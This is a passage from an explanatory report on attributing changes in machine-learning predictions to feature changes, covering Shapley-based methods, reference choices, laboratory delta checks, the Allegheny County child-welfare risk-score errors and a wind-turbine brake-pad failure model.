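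Both methods' contributions add up to 2, so checking the total doesn't reveal the problem. *Delta-XAI* (Kim et al.) proves that subtracted contributions always add up to the prediction change if the attribution method meets two conditions. Its contributions must add up for a single prediction, and its contributions for the difference between two functions must equal the difference between its contributions for each function. Shapley values with a fixed reference meet both conditions, but an unchanged feature can still get a share, as in the example above. With other methods, even the total can be wrong. *Delta-XAI* reports that subtraction gave misleading results with Dynamask, which learns which parts of a record to hide and doesn't produce contributions that add up.

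The two approaches agree when the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, on the scale in use. In log-odds, for example, the Monday-to-Friday model gives +0.1 for temperature and +1.5 for vibration whatever the reference. The two approaches also agree when the old case is the reference for both sets of contributions, because the old case's contributions are then all zero.

Subtraction is still useful for showing how a feature's role has changed relative to the average turbine. The heat of the brake matters three times as much now that the brake is in use for longer, and an engineer may want to know that. Subtraction also takes little computation, because one set of contributions per day is enough to compare any two days. The risk is reporting that the change in temperature added 1, when the correct statement is that temperature now contributes 1 more than before.

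### Reference, scale and impossible rows

The old case is the natural reference for a change, but there may be several old cases to choose from. A turbine that is often idle at weekends will look different on Monday than on Sunday for routine reasons, so the previous Monday may be a better comparison. The contributions will differ depending on which old case is used, and all of them can be correct.

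The choice between probability and log-odds matters more when comparing predictions than within a single prediction. If a model adds up the contributions of its readings in log-odds, two readings that push the risk in the same direction will rank in the same order on both scales. A given step in log-odds changes a risk near 0% or 100% much less than one near 50%, so sorting a fleet of turbines by the size of one reading's contribution can put different turbines at the top on each scale. Percentage points are usually easier to explain to people who see the prediction as a percentage.

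The hardest choice is how to handle mixed rows that describe an impossible turbine, such as one in both "normal" and "reduced" power mode, or one whose mean temperature is higher than its maximum. For features calculated from the same sensor, the simplest remedy is to switch the sensor's whole record and recalculate them all, which gives one contribution per sensor.

Kim and colleagues measured how far different ways of filling in values removed from medical records departed from realistic data. Zeros scored 0.840, averages 0.222 and the patient's last known value 0.093 (lower is more realistic). This is another reason to use the recent past as the reference.

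A more elaborate remedy is to estimate what the unswitched readings would probably have been, given the switched ones. Statisticians call this the *conditional* approach, and they call leaving the unswitched readings alone the *marginal* approach. The conditional approach produces more plausible rows, but it can assign a contribution to a feature that the model ignores. In the earlier example of two matching gearbox sensors, where the model uses only A, the marginal approach gives A the full 0.2 in log-odds and B nothing. Under the conditional approach, switching only B also raises the estimate for A, so the prediction changes and each sensor gets 0.1. The marginal answer is better if the question is about the model, and the conditional answer is better if it is about the gearbox.

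### Sensor records and patient histories

Many models use a moving window of past readings. Kim and colleagues split the prediction change in such models into the effect of readings that have just entered the window, the change in the effect of readings still in it, and the effect of readings that have dropped out. If a model uses the highest brake temperature of the past three days, the predicted risk can fall on Friday because a hot Tuesday has left the window, and nothing in Friday's readings would explain the fall.

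Running an ordinary attribution method at each time step may leave little to compare. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) did this for two patients at consecutive moments during circulatory failure. Some results were almost empty for earlier readings, so they gave no information about what had mattered before the failure began.

*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) introduced FIT, an early method for explaining the change in a prediction. It works with any model that reads measurements over time, such as a patient's vital signs. FIT measures how far the predicted probabilities have shifted since the last time step, then how much of that shift remains unexplained if the model gets only one of the new readings. The reading's score is the first amount minus the second. On simulated data where the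 right answer was known, FIT scored 0.80 at separating important readings from unimportant ones, compared with 0.57 for the best other method and 0.5 for chance. A reading's score shows how much it contributed to the shift, but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

In *DeltaSHAP*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) used Shapley values to get the direction of each contribution as well. They compare the current prediction with what the model would have predicted if no new measurements had arrived and each patient's last known values had been carried forward. The method averages over 25 random orders of adding the new measurements, and it only needs to query the model. They tested it on two sets of intensive care records with about 40,000 stays each, one for predicting deterioration and the other for predicting sepsis. They removed the readings that each method ranked highest, one after another,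 and measured how far the prediction moved. DeltaSHAP scored 22.6 on the deterioration data, against 14.0 for the best alternative, and 3.7 against 3.3 on the sepsis data.

The large margin on the first dataset probably overstates DeltaSHAP's advantage, because the test replaced each removed reading with the last known value, which is the same comparison DeltaSHAP makes. Most of the competing methods were built to explain single predictions against other references. Another method did slightly better on some of the other measures, such as the loss of the model's ability to tell deteriorating patients from stable ones.

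Three other recent methods explain one prediction at a time, although people may want to use them to follow a patient over time. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) improves on *integrated gradients*, which moves the input in small steps from a reference, usually all zeros, to its actual values. For each reading, integrated gradients multiplies each step by the slope of the model's output and adds up the results. Shrinking a whole record towards zero produces records unlike any in the training data, so TIMING keeps random stretches of the record at their real values. As a result, its contributions aren't guaranteed to add up to the difference in output. TIMING also needs gradients, so it can't be used with tree models.

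Jang and colleagues compared TIMING with 13 other methods by removing highly ranked readings one at a time and adding up the size of each change in the prediction. Earlier tests removed them all at once, which lets effects in opposite directions cancel. For predictions of patients' deaths, TIMING scored 0.366 and ordinary integrated gradients 0.342, a small gap given standard errors of 0.021. On data from a boiler, TIMING's score was about double. On an artificial dataset, TIMING found far fewer of the readings that determined the outcome than the best method did, with a recall of 0.43 against 0.85. This doesn't necessarily mean TIMING misrepresents the model, because the model may have learned to rely on other readings.

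*DynSurvX* (Nguyen and Guilloux, 2026) explains models that predict how long a patient will survive and update the prediction after each visit. It first treats the whole history of each measurement, such as a blood test, as a single feature. It then divides only the most important histories into shorter periods, which took 41–80% less computation than an existing method. Because it reports each feature's share of the total size of all contributions, ignoring their signs, it is a poor guide to what changed. For example, if two features contribute +3 and −1 in one month and +1 and −1 in the next, the second feature's share doubles from 25% to 50% although its contribution is the same.

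They tested the method on simulated patients, on 312 people with a liver disease, and on a group of people with breast cancer, using three survival models each time. In the simulation, the model that predicted best also gave the explanations closest to each feature's true importance. For breast cancer, the three models predicted about equally well, but their explanations differed substantially. A doctor who treated any one of those explanations as a description of the disease would be relying on an arbitrary choice of model.

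*DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) calculates a Shapley value for each feature in each period, such as albumin in the third year, using either the marginal or the conditional approach. Anokhina and colleagues compared both with known Shapley values on artificial data with strong links over time. The conditional version had half the typical error of the marginal one for one survival model (0.0032 against 0.0064), but twice the error for the other (0.0273 against 0.0135), which is about what random numbers would give. They suggest that the second model had not learned the links over time that the conditional version assumes.

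The choice between the marginal and conditional versions also affected the results for real patients with liver disease. For the second model, the marginal version put nearly all the importance on the latest visit, while the conditional version gave more to earlier ones. A test that removed important readings didn't establish which version was better, because it replaced them in the same way as the marginal version does, which, as Anokhina and colleagues acknowledge, favours that version.

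### When the model has changed

The second bracket of the decomposition, f₂(x₂) − f₁(x₂), compares two models on the same row. The feature values are the same for both models, so there is no old value to switch back to, and the calculation needs some other reference. Subtracting each feature's contribution under f₁ from its contribution under f₂ is a natural method here.

In the retrained turbine example, one can compare Friday's row with Monday's under both versions of the model. Under the old version, temperature contributes 1.7 percentage points and vibration 26.5. Under the new one, they contribute 1.1 and 0. The differences of −0.6 and −26.5 add up to −27.1, which is the full effect of the update because both versions give Monday's row the same risk. If the update had also changed the risk for Monday's row, the differences would not include that change, and it would have to be reported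 separately.

In *Delta-Audit*, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) call this subtraction *Delta-Attribution*. They tested it on 45 combinations of dataset, model type and update. To get each contribution, they replaced one feature with its average and measured the change in output. They also checked whether the differences in contributions added up to the actual change in the model's output. The sum matched exactly in several cases where the update should make no real difference, such as a faster way of searching the same data. For random forests, the differences had an average total size of 36, but their sum missed the actual change by 30.

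One reason for this large discrepancy is that replacing features one at a time misses effects that depend on several of them. Another may be the log-odds scale, since forests often predict probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite unless one adds a small correction. Hemmat and Fatemi treat the discrepancy as a warning that the individual differences may be unreliable, and anyone who subtracts contributions could run the same check.

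Someone responsible for thousands of cases may prefer to know where two versions of a model disagree. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) presents DeltaXplainer, which finds simple rules that describe where they do. For the turbine model, a rule might be "vibration between 4 and 4.5". For language models, *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) argues that developers should directly explain how behaviour shifted between versions, taking into account what they did to the model.

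### When there is no single model to query

Businesses often ask how much each change contributed to a figure that no model predicted, such as revenue or the number of crashes. *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (Sharma, Li and Jiao, 2022) gives the example of a system that crashes when its load reaches 0.9. Three inputs, which add 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 to the load, all switch on at once. The third alone would cause a crash, but the first two would do so only together. Averaging each input's contribution over the six orders in which the inputs could be switched on attributes two thirds of the crash to the third input and one sixth to each of the others.

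This calculation is easy because the rule for a crash is known. In a real system, someone has to estimate what the figure would have been with different inputs. Sharma and colleagues did this for the number of ads matched to each search in a search engine's advertising system. They drew a causal graph, which is a diagram of what affects what. In their graph, the number of searches and the demand from advertisers determine the figure for each category of search, and these figures combine into the total. They used six months of logs to model each category, which is more stable than the total.

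The contributions don't have to add up to the observed change, because two days with identical inputs could still differ by chance. Sharma and colleagues recommend a reference from the same hour or day of the week to keep the gap small. In simulations, their method was more accurate than ordinary Shapley values. They also applied it to five unusual days in late 2021 and linked its results to outside events, including "Cheetah Day", but this is weaker evidence because people can often find an event that fits. If the diagram leaves out a connection in the system, the contributions can be wrong even when they add up to the observed change.

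### Contributions and causes

A queryable model's inputs, by contrast, cause its output in a straightforward sense, because the model calculates the output from them. Budhathoki and colleagues point out that this is true regardless of any causal relationships between the inputs and the real-world outcome. Vibration contributed 26.5 of the 28.2 percentage points in the turbine's predicted risk, and that attribution would be correct even if vibration had nothing to do with brake pads.

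Damping the vibration, like icing the temperature sensor, could lower the predicted risk without repairing the brake. The contribution also only approximates how the model would respond. Putting Monday's vibration back into Friday's row lowers the predicted risk by 27.1 points, but the Shapley value is 26.5 because the average includes orders in which the temperature had not yet risen. A real measure, such as running the turbine at reduced power, would also change the temperature and probably many other readings. Sarpong and Commey reserve the term "causal feature effect" for the result of an intervention like this. An engineer can estimate the new prediction by giving the model a complete row for a turbine at reduced power, but would need a trial or an inspection to find out whether the brake would last longer.

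## How experts read raw changes without access to the model

Someone who has only the readings and the predicted risk can't do any of these calculations. An engineer can still investigate what happened to the turbine, using methods older than machine learning. Experts usually start by checking whether each change is unusual, when it happened and what else changed with it. They then think of a possible cause, look for similar past cases and decide what to inspect. Medical laboratories have some of the clearest written rules for the early steps, because they constantly compare patients' new results with old ones.

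### How much the reading normally varies

Laboratories call the comparison of two successive results from one patient a *delta check*. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian national recommendations, gives a formula for how large a difference has to be before it means anything:

reference change value = √2 × Z × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV_A is the imprecision of the measurement and CV_I is the normal variation within one person, both expressed as percentages. Z depends on the accepted false-alarm rate, and is 1.96 for 5% and 2.58 for 1%. The formula includes √2 because both the old and new results vary.

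*Moving percentage of failed delta checks* calculates this limit for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. The laboratory's measurements varied by 2.5% and a person's creatinine normally varies by 4.7%, so with Z at 2.58 the limit is 19%. A smaller change could still be a sign of disease, but ordinary variation is enough to explain it.

The same arithmetic applies to the invented turbine whose predicted risk rose from 11.9% on Monday to 40.1% on Friday. Its vibration rose by 0.2 mm/s, which is twice the standard deviation of its readings over the past month. A single reading that far from the average would be fairly unusual, but the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 0.14 mm/s, not 0.1. If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, two ordinary days would differ by 0.2 mm/s or more about 16% of the time. The changes in temperature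 and wind speed were even less unusual. An engineer would reasonably conclude that little had happened to the turbine, and could not know that the vibration had crossed a threshold in the model and caused nearly all of the rise in predicted risk.

Whether a change is unusual depends on whose variation it is compared with. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) lists typical variation for 21 blood tests. Creatinine varies by 4.4% within one person but by 16.2% between people, so a result can be normal for the population and very unusual for the patient. *Prediction interval* gives an invented example in which a patient's glucose goes from 4.22 to 5.11 mmol/L in a day. Both results are within the normal range of 3.88 to 5.55, but the rise is larger than expected from the patient's earlier results. An engineer who has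 looked after one turbine for years has a similar baseline for that turbine, which a model lacks if it receives only the latest values.

### When it changed, and what changed with it

Normal variation also depends on what the machine is doing. *Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry* (2025) describes equipment for which experts set alarms by hand, based on a document about how the equipment should work. The alarm rules use the equipment's operating mode, the current step within that mode and how long the step has lasted. A vibration that is normal during start-up may be worrying an hour later, and a model that receives weekly averages can't distinguish the two.

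Timing also helps to narrow down the cause, because a shorter interval leaves fewer possible explanations. Suppose a turbine's vibration rises from 3.9 to 4.6 mm/s, well beyond the 5% limit of about 0.28. If it jumped within a minute, just after a technician replaced a cable, the engineer should suspect the cable. A slow climb over three weeks looks more like wear. For routine hospital tests, Rimac and colleagues advise comparing results two to five days apart, because over longer periods a difference is more likely to have some cause other than a mislabelled sample.

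Experts next compare readings that should move together. Some relationships are strict. Conjugated bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so a result that shows more conjugated than total bilirubin must be an error. Others are looser, such as the ratio of urea to creatinine. Rimac and colleagues caution that disease and treatment can also disturb these looser relationships, so an odd ratio doesn't prove a laboratory error.

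Engineers use related readings in the same way. In a case from GE Vernova's *Deviation Caught*, the vibration at one end of a combustion turbine rose above its normal range, as did many of the turbine's other vibration readings. The site's staff traced the problem to how the clutch was engaging. In GE Vernova's *AI Detects Early Warning of Erratic Bearing Vibration on a Gas Turbine*, the operator responded to an erratic reading by adjusting the control logic to avoid an unnecessary shutdown and scheduling a replacement for a faulty vibration sensor.

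When sensors agree, that is good evidence of a physical cause only if they can't all fail together. The readings from two sensors that share a power supply or a data logger may rise at the same moment because of an electrical fault. The engineer may know how the sensors are wired, or can look it up, but the model's inputs rarely include this information.

### From a pattern to a cause

To get any further, the expert has to ask what physical, clinical or commercial process would produce the pattern. This takes causal knowledge, even in cases that look obvious. Barocas and colleagues point out that people can connect a feature to an action only because they already have a causal model. A higher income, for example, could come from a new job, a raise or longer hours. A loan officer could identify a new job by checking the length of employment, which would go back to zero. A sales manager who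 sees a customer's orders halve may remember that the customer closes its factory every August.

In maintenance, engineers often put this knowledge in a table that links each type of failure to the sensors that should detect it. *FailureSensorIQ* (2025) gives an example for turbines, in which the power sensor helps detect an imbalance. An engineer can look up which failures would explain the changed readings. It is just as important to check whether each of those failures should also have changed sensors that stayed the same. The table can include failures that have never happened on this fleet, which a model trained on the fleet's records could not have learned about.

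Past cases are another source of evidence if someone recorded how they turned out. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an AI assistant that finds past vibration recordings similar to a new one, along with the notes technicians wrote at the time. A model trained only on sensor readings would not have access to those notes. The assistant's instructions warn that a past recording labelled as a cable or sensor fault may match the new one because it shows clear signs of that fault, or only because the background noise is similar. Engineers who rely on memory to find a similar case can also mistake similar noise for a similar fault.

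The last step is to decide what to inspect. The best check is usually a cheap one whose result would differ depending on the cause. For the turbine whose vibration jumped to 4.6, reading a second sensor on the same bearing costs almost nothing, swapping the cable costs a little more, and sending technicians up the tower to open the bearing is expensive. Similarly, when a laboratory result fails a delta check, staff consider whether someone mixed up the samples, look at the quality control data and the condition of the sample, and read the patient's medical records, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*. The international standard for machine diagnostics (ISO, 2025) also treats maintenance records as an essential input, and gives guidance on attaching a level of confidence to each diagnosis.

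An inspection can provide much better evidence than the readings. GE Vernova's *Early warning anomaly detection of an increased bearing vibration* reports that after an alert at an aluminium rolling site, staff opened a motor bearing and found heavy wear on its lower half and contaminants in the housing. After they polished and reassembled the bearing, the vibration returned to normal. This is fairly convincing for this motor, but GE Vernova sells the monitoring software and chose which cases to publish, so its examples don't show how often staff found no fault after an alert.

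### What the result describes

This procedure gives the engineer a hypothesis about the turbine, such as "the bearing is wearing out". An inspection can confirm the hypothesis or rule it out, but neither result establishes why the model raised its prediction, because the model may have responded to something else.

With records from many turbines, the engineer can also calculate how strongly each feature correlates with the predicted risk. This doesn't reveal how the model makes its predictions either. Suppose vibration and temperature have a correlation of 0.9 across the fleet, and the model's log-odds rise linearly with temperature and depend on nothing else. Vibration then has a correlation of 0.9 with the log-odds, although the model never uses it. The engineer can use vibration to guess roughly what the model will predict for an ordinary turbine. But if a loose bolt makes one turbine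 shake without heating it, the prediction won't change.

A model may use a feature even when the correlation is near zero, because opposite effects, like those of debt in the earlier credit example, can cancel across the whole list of applicants.

If two records have identical inputs but different predictions, either someone changed the model, its output is partly random, or it uses information missing from the records. The engineer can also fit a second model to the recorded inputs and predictions, and test it on records that weren't used to fit it. If the second model does well, it will help predict the first model's output on similar turbines, though it may rely on different features.

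People who know machine learning seem to be more careful about such inferences. In *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2022) showed business process analysts predictions with plots of how each feature had affected them. Participants with machine learning expertise found the plots easier to understand but were more reluctant to recommend a decision, because the plots mainly showed correlations. Raw changes deserve at least as much caution, since they, unlike the plots, are not based on the model.

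The expert's hypothesis can still be useful, because the expert and the model may be responding to the same underlying condition. A worn bearing both vibrates and heats up. If the model raised the risk because of the heat and the engineer suspects wear because of the vibration, the engineer has still diagnosed the turbine correctly despite being wrong about why the predicted risk rose. The diagnosis is what matters when deciding whether to order a new bearing.

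This works less well when the model predicts something different from what the expert is judging. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania, says its risk model estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. A worker deciding whether a phone call needs an investigation may be thinking of a more immediate danger, and could find nothing alarming in a call that the model correctly gives a high score.

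### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

The same county provides some of the best evidence on what experts do when a model is wrong. In August 2016 it began showing a risk score from 1 to 20 to the workers who answer its child welfare hotline. These workers decide whether to "screen in" each referral, which means sending someone to investigate. One model estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home, and another estimated the chance of a further referral. The worker saw the highest score from either model for any child in the referral. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the system flagged the referral as a "mandatory screen-in", though a worker could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

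Some of these scores were wrong. The system looked up the model's inputs in the county's databases in real time, and some lookups wrongly returned zero. The model could therefore score a family with a long history as if it had none. Some inputs also changed later for ordinary reasons, for example when the county identified a different person as the perpetrator, but this probably had less effect on the scores.

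De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with scores recalculated later from corrected data for 11,802 referrals up to December 2017. They excluded referrals that the county was legally required to investigate and those that already had an open investigation. Errors were common, but most were small. Counts in a later analysis, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, imply that the score was exactly right in 22% of referrals, too low in 53% and too high in 24%. The mandatory flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had it, and only 41 others had it by mistake.

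Besides seeing the score, the workers had spoken to the caller and could search county records containing hundreds of items, including the family's demographics, criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare services. These records still held the correct values when the model had received zeros. The score came with no explanation or list of its inputs. Many of the workers had done the job before the score was introduced.

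They clearly paid attention to the score. The share of referrals they investigated stayed at about 45% overall, but among those that deserved the flag it went from 58% before the tool to 71% after. They didn't follow it blindly either:

| Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All with the mandatory flag | 66% |
| With the flag by mistake | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
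| Shown a score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

Among the referrals that should have been flagged, workers investigated about the same share regardless of the score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. Later outcomes also supported their choices fairly well. Of the investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county later provided services in more than half of those whose score was too low and in 15% of the others.

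Workers didn't need to detect the errors to investigate more of the referrals whose displayed score was too low. Among referrals with the same displayed score, these had, by definition, higher corrected risk scores. Giving some weight to the caller's story or the family's history would have been enough. De-Arteaga and colleagues show that workers used other information, and that it often pointed in the right direction.

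The evidence about scores that were too high is weaker. Workers investigated 57% of the wrongly flagged referrals and 66% of all flagged ones, but if there were only about 40 wrongly flagged referrals, the 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Except at the highest scores, workers investigated referrals with overestimated scores about as often as those with correct scores.

The later analysis controlled for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. It also found that other data about a case could partly predict the errors. Among referrals with the same corrected score, those whose displayed score was too low had 1.7 times the odds of being investigated. Once investigated, they had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. So these families were probably at higher risk in ways that even the corrected score missed, and the workers noticed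 some of that risk. For the mandatory flag, Fogliato and colleagues found weak signs of the opposite pattern. Workers seemed more likely to investigate when the flag appeared by mistake, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to anything, but with 41 cases, neither result met their threshold for statistical significance.

Their data also allow a rough test of whether the workers and the model were responding to the same thing. Before the tool existed, workers investigated 65% of the referrals that would have had the flag and 61% of the rest, so their judgement and the model's often differed on individual cases. The two agreed more closely on average. The share of referrals that workers investigated rose with the score the model would have given, with a correlation of 0.90 across the score levels.

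None of this directly tests how people read changes in feature values. The workers saw a family's records and a score, not a list of what had changed since the last referral. The study has no data on which records they opened, so it can't separate the effect of the records from that of the phone call. Still, it suggests that taking the records away would have been a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that workers might have noticed the zeros if the tool had displayed the values it was using, but they worry that workers might also have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records.

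### Patients who look identical to the algorithm

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) has a cleaner test of whether experts have information that a model lacks. The study covered 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or intestines. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine characteristics such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, including 99% of those who turned out to need admission. Admitting only those with a score above 1 would have put 80% in hospital, including 98% of those who needed admission. This rule was right for 60% of all patients, and the doctors were right for 55%.

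Alur and colleagues then paired patients who were identical on all nine inputs and checked how swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have affected the number of errors. If doctors had no useful information beyond the nine inputs, a swap would be as likely to help as to hurt. A swap would have changed the number of errors in 44 of 1,000 pairs. In 42 of these, the doctor had admitted the patient who needed it and sent the other one home. Chance would produce a result this lopsided less than once in a thousand tries.

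So the doctors had useful information even though a simple rule was more accurate overall. They might have known, for example, that a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score doesn't include. The score also sorts some test results into bands, so doctors may have gained something from seeing the exact values. However, Alur and colleagues got similar results with other definitions of the inputs. They acknowledge that their test doesn't account for decisions that affect the outcome. This could matter here because urgent hospital treatment counted as a sign that a patient had needed admission, and only patients in hospital can receive it.

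### Chance findings and base rates

Experts can also see patterns that aren't there, especially when they have a lot of data. Suppose a turbine has 300 independent features, and each has a 1% chance of looking unusual in a normal week. (All the turbine numbers from here on are invented.) On average, three features will look unusual each week, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An engineer who looks for an unusual change to explain a higher risk will nearly always find one.

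Real features overlap, so unusual values tend to appear together, although their average number stays the same. If the 300 features came from 30 sensors, with ten near-identical features per sensor, the chance of seeing anything unusual would fall to 26%, but ten features would then stand out together and look like ten separate pieces of evidence, even though they all came from one sensor.

The engineer could use a stricter limit, but would then miss more of the small changes that matter. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% across 300 independent features, the engineer would have to flag only changes at least about 3.8 standard deviations from normal, instead of 2.6. Deciding in advance which features are relevant is often better. With five features, the chance of a false alarm is also about 5% at the original limit.

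Even a change that really does precede failures may be weak evidence of one. Suppose vibration rises before 60% of failures and in 5% of normal weeks, and that 1% of weeks end in failure. In 10,000 weeks, one would expect:

| | Vibration rose | No rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No failure | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of the 555 rises came before a failure, so the chance of failure after a rise is about 11%. An engineer who announced after every rise that the turbine was about to fail would be wrong about eight times out of nine. But 11% is far higher than the usual 1%, and may well justify an inspection. If technicians climbed the tower after every rise, they would make about nine climbs for each failure they caught, which is worthwhile if catching a failure saves more than the cost of nine climbs.

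Delta checks show why base rates matter. Laboratories first used them largely to catch errors such as mixed-up samples. Barcodes and automation have since made mix-ups rarer, so an alarm is now much less likely to be caused by one. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* suggests that the checks are now more useful for noticing real changes in a patient's condition.

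Experts can also easily count the same evidence twice. If the model has already raised the risk from 1% to 11% because of the vibration, noticing the vibration gives an engineer no reason to raise it further. A second, independent sign that was equally informative would raise it to 59%, but another average from the same vibration sensor would leave it at about 11%.

### Hindsight and how to test a reading

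After a failure, people look back through the data and find the rise in vibration. They don't usually check the weeks when nothing happened, so they miss the other 495 rises. They learn that 60% of failures followed a rise, and can easily conclude that 60% of rises lead to failure.

An engineer who knows that the predicted risk went up will also look for bad news in the readings, or for good news if it went down. A warmer brake could explain a higher risk because heat wears the pad, or a lower one because the heat dried out some damp. If the engineer would have accepted the same change as an explanation of either result, it doesn't explain the one that occurred. Engineers can guard against this by writing down what they infer from the changes before they see the score. Someone else can also mix in cases with false scores to test whether the engineer explains those just as confidently.

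The best protection is to test the idea on cases that weren't used to form it. The engineer might use last year's records to form a rule, such as "a rise of 0.3 mm/s within a week means a failure within a month", and write it down before opening this year's. The test has to include the weeks without failures, or it can't reveal false alarms. Splitting the records by date or by turbine is safer than splitting them at random, because neighbouring weeks from the same turbine are almost the same case.

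Failures are rare, so such a test may take a long time. At one failure a month, there are only 12 in a year. If the rule caught seven of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 85%. Trying more rules on the same records also makes it more likely that a useless one will pass. If the engineer tries 20 independent useless rules, each with a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

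The method that Alur and colleagues used for doctors could test whether the engineer's reading adds anything to the model's score. One would pair weeks with the same predicted risk, swap the engineer's written judgements within each pair, and count how often the swap makes the judgements less accurate. The test needs only a record of the model's scores, the engineer's judgements and which turbines failed, so it can be done without access to the model.

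## Two systems that show experts what changed: wind turbines and sales accounts

Most experts see changes in data through software, whose designers decide which changes to show and what the accompanying words imply. Two teams have described these decisions in detail. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked with the energy company Iberdrola to predict brake pad failures in wind turbines, and LinkedIn generated short explanations for its sales staff. In both cases, the users knew the subject well but couldn't examine the model themselves.

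### The brake pad models

The sensors on Iberdrola's turbines record temperatures, pressures, vibration, wind speed and power output at regular intervals. Wang used data from 70 turbines, with about 7.9 million rows of sensor readings and a list of 16,898 stoppages. To create features, the software first summarised each signal within each interval by its minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, then combined those summaries over a longer window, for example by adding them up or taking the highest. The team then removed irrelevant features, leaving 318.

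Some of these features are hard to picture. One is the maximum of the standard deviation of the brake's hydraulic pressure, which measures how unsteady the pressure was in the most unsteady interval of the window. Another is the sum of a column called COD_WO, which appears to hold work-order numbers. The first feature at least describes something physical, but an engineer could not compare a sum of reference numbers with anything on the turbine.

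The team trained seven models with XGBoost, which builds sums of decision trees. Each model predicts failures at a different *lead time*, or number of days ahead: 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. The data contained 943 examples with a failure and 1,498 without. On the 30% held back for testing, between 94% and 99% of each model's failure warnings were correct, and each model predicted between 93% and 99% of the failures.

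These results may be too optimistic. At about one failure a month, 943 separate failures would take nearly 80 years, so many of the examples must describe the same failures at slightly different times. If examples of the same failure were in both the training and test data, the test was easier than predicting a new failure would be.

### When the data change, and when only the model does

The analysts who monitor the turbines have to tell the maintenance engineers which turbines need attention and why. In an example from Zytek and colleagues, an analyst might write that turbine 50's brake pad is predicted to fail because the brake caliper temperature has increased. The temperature record is enough to show the increase, but showing that the increase led to the prediction takes some evidence about the model.

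It also matters which two predictions the analyst is comparing. Wang distinguishes three cases:

| What stays the same | Example | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Predictions made on 10 and 17 January, each for ten days later | Different | Same |
| Date of the data | Predictions made on 10 January for 20 and 30 January | Same | Different |
| Date predicted | Predictions made on 1 and 11 January, both for 21 January | Different | Different |

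Changes in feature values can fully explain the prediction change only in the first case; in the second, no feature values change. For example, using data from 10 January 2020, the models predicted that turbine WK001's risk of failure was 11.6% for five days ahead, 43.9% for ten days ahead and 16.0% for fifteen. All three predictions use the same readings, so an engineer could not find the cause of the jump to 43.9% by searching them. The jump may be due as much to differences between the separately trained models as to the brake itself.

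In the third case, the data and the model both change. The predicted risk for turbine WK002 on 22 February 2020 was 14.7% fifteen days beforehand, 8.0% ten days beforehand, 6.4% five days beforehand and 9.7% on the day itself. Each figure comes from a different model, so one would have to separate the effect of the new data from the effect of switching models before concluding that the brake was gradually looking healthier until the last few days.

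### What Wang says about changes in values

Wang's thesis considers showing changes in feature values, predictions and contributions. Changes in feature values may contain the most information, but on their own they are often less useful for explaining a prediction, because a feature can change a lot without the prediction reflecting it. Wang still thinks it helps to highlight them, because analysts and engineers know the subject and can connect the values with the predictions without any information about the model.

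This argument is reasonable, but the thesis doesn't test it. Wang cites research suggesting that people understand something more easily when they compare it with an alternative, and says that the system had not yet had a thorough user study. Experts may also draw connections that are true of the turbine but not of the model, as in the earlier example of a vibration sensor that correlates with the predicted risk although the model ignores it.

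Changes in predictions matter because people's decisions may change with them. Changes in contributions show how a feature's role has changed. Wang suggests looking more closely at a case if a feature's contribution changes a lot while its value and the prediction barely change. This can happen when a second feature alters the effect of the first and a third offsets the resulting change in the prediction.

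### Turbine WK001 in January 2020

Wang demonstrates the approach on a page called Compare Cases, where the user chooses a model, a turbine and two dates. In the example, the model that predicts zero days ahead gives turbine WK001 an 82.7% probability of being normal on 10 January 2020 and 88.2% on 30 January. The predicted risk of failure therefore fell from 17.3% to 11.8%. Both predictions count as "normal", so a page that showed only the predicted category would have hidden the change. Wang added an option to display probabilities for this reason.

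Below the predictions is a table of features. It gives each feature's value on both dates and the change in its contribution, which the system calculates with SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. The user can sort by the largest change in contribution, the largest increase or the largest decrease, and can limit the list to one category of features. Another option reveals the original contributions. These are the three features whose contributions changed most, with a total for the rest worked out from the two predictions:

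| Feature | 10 January | 30 January | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of the standard deviation of brake hydraulic pressure | −0.259 | +0.043 | +0.302 |
| Maximum generation lost in a stoppage | +0.035 | −0.230 | −0.265 |
| Sum of the minimum of a vibration signal | −0.189 | +0.063 | +0.252 |
| The other 315 features, if contributions are in log-odds | | | −0.74 |
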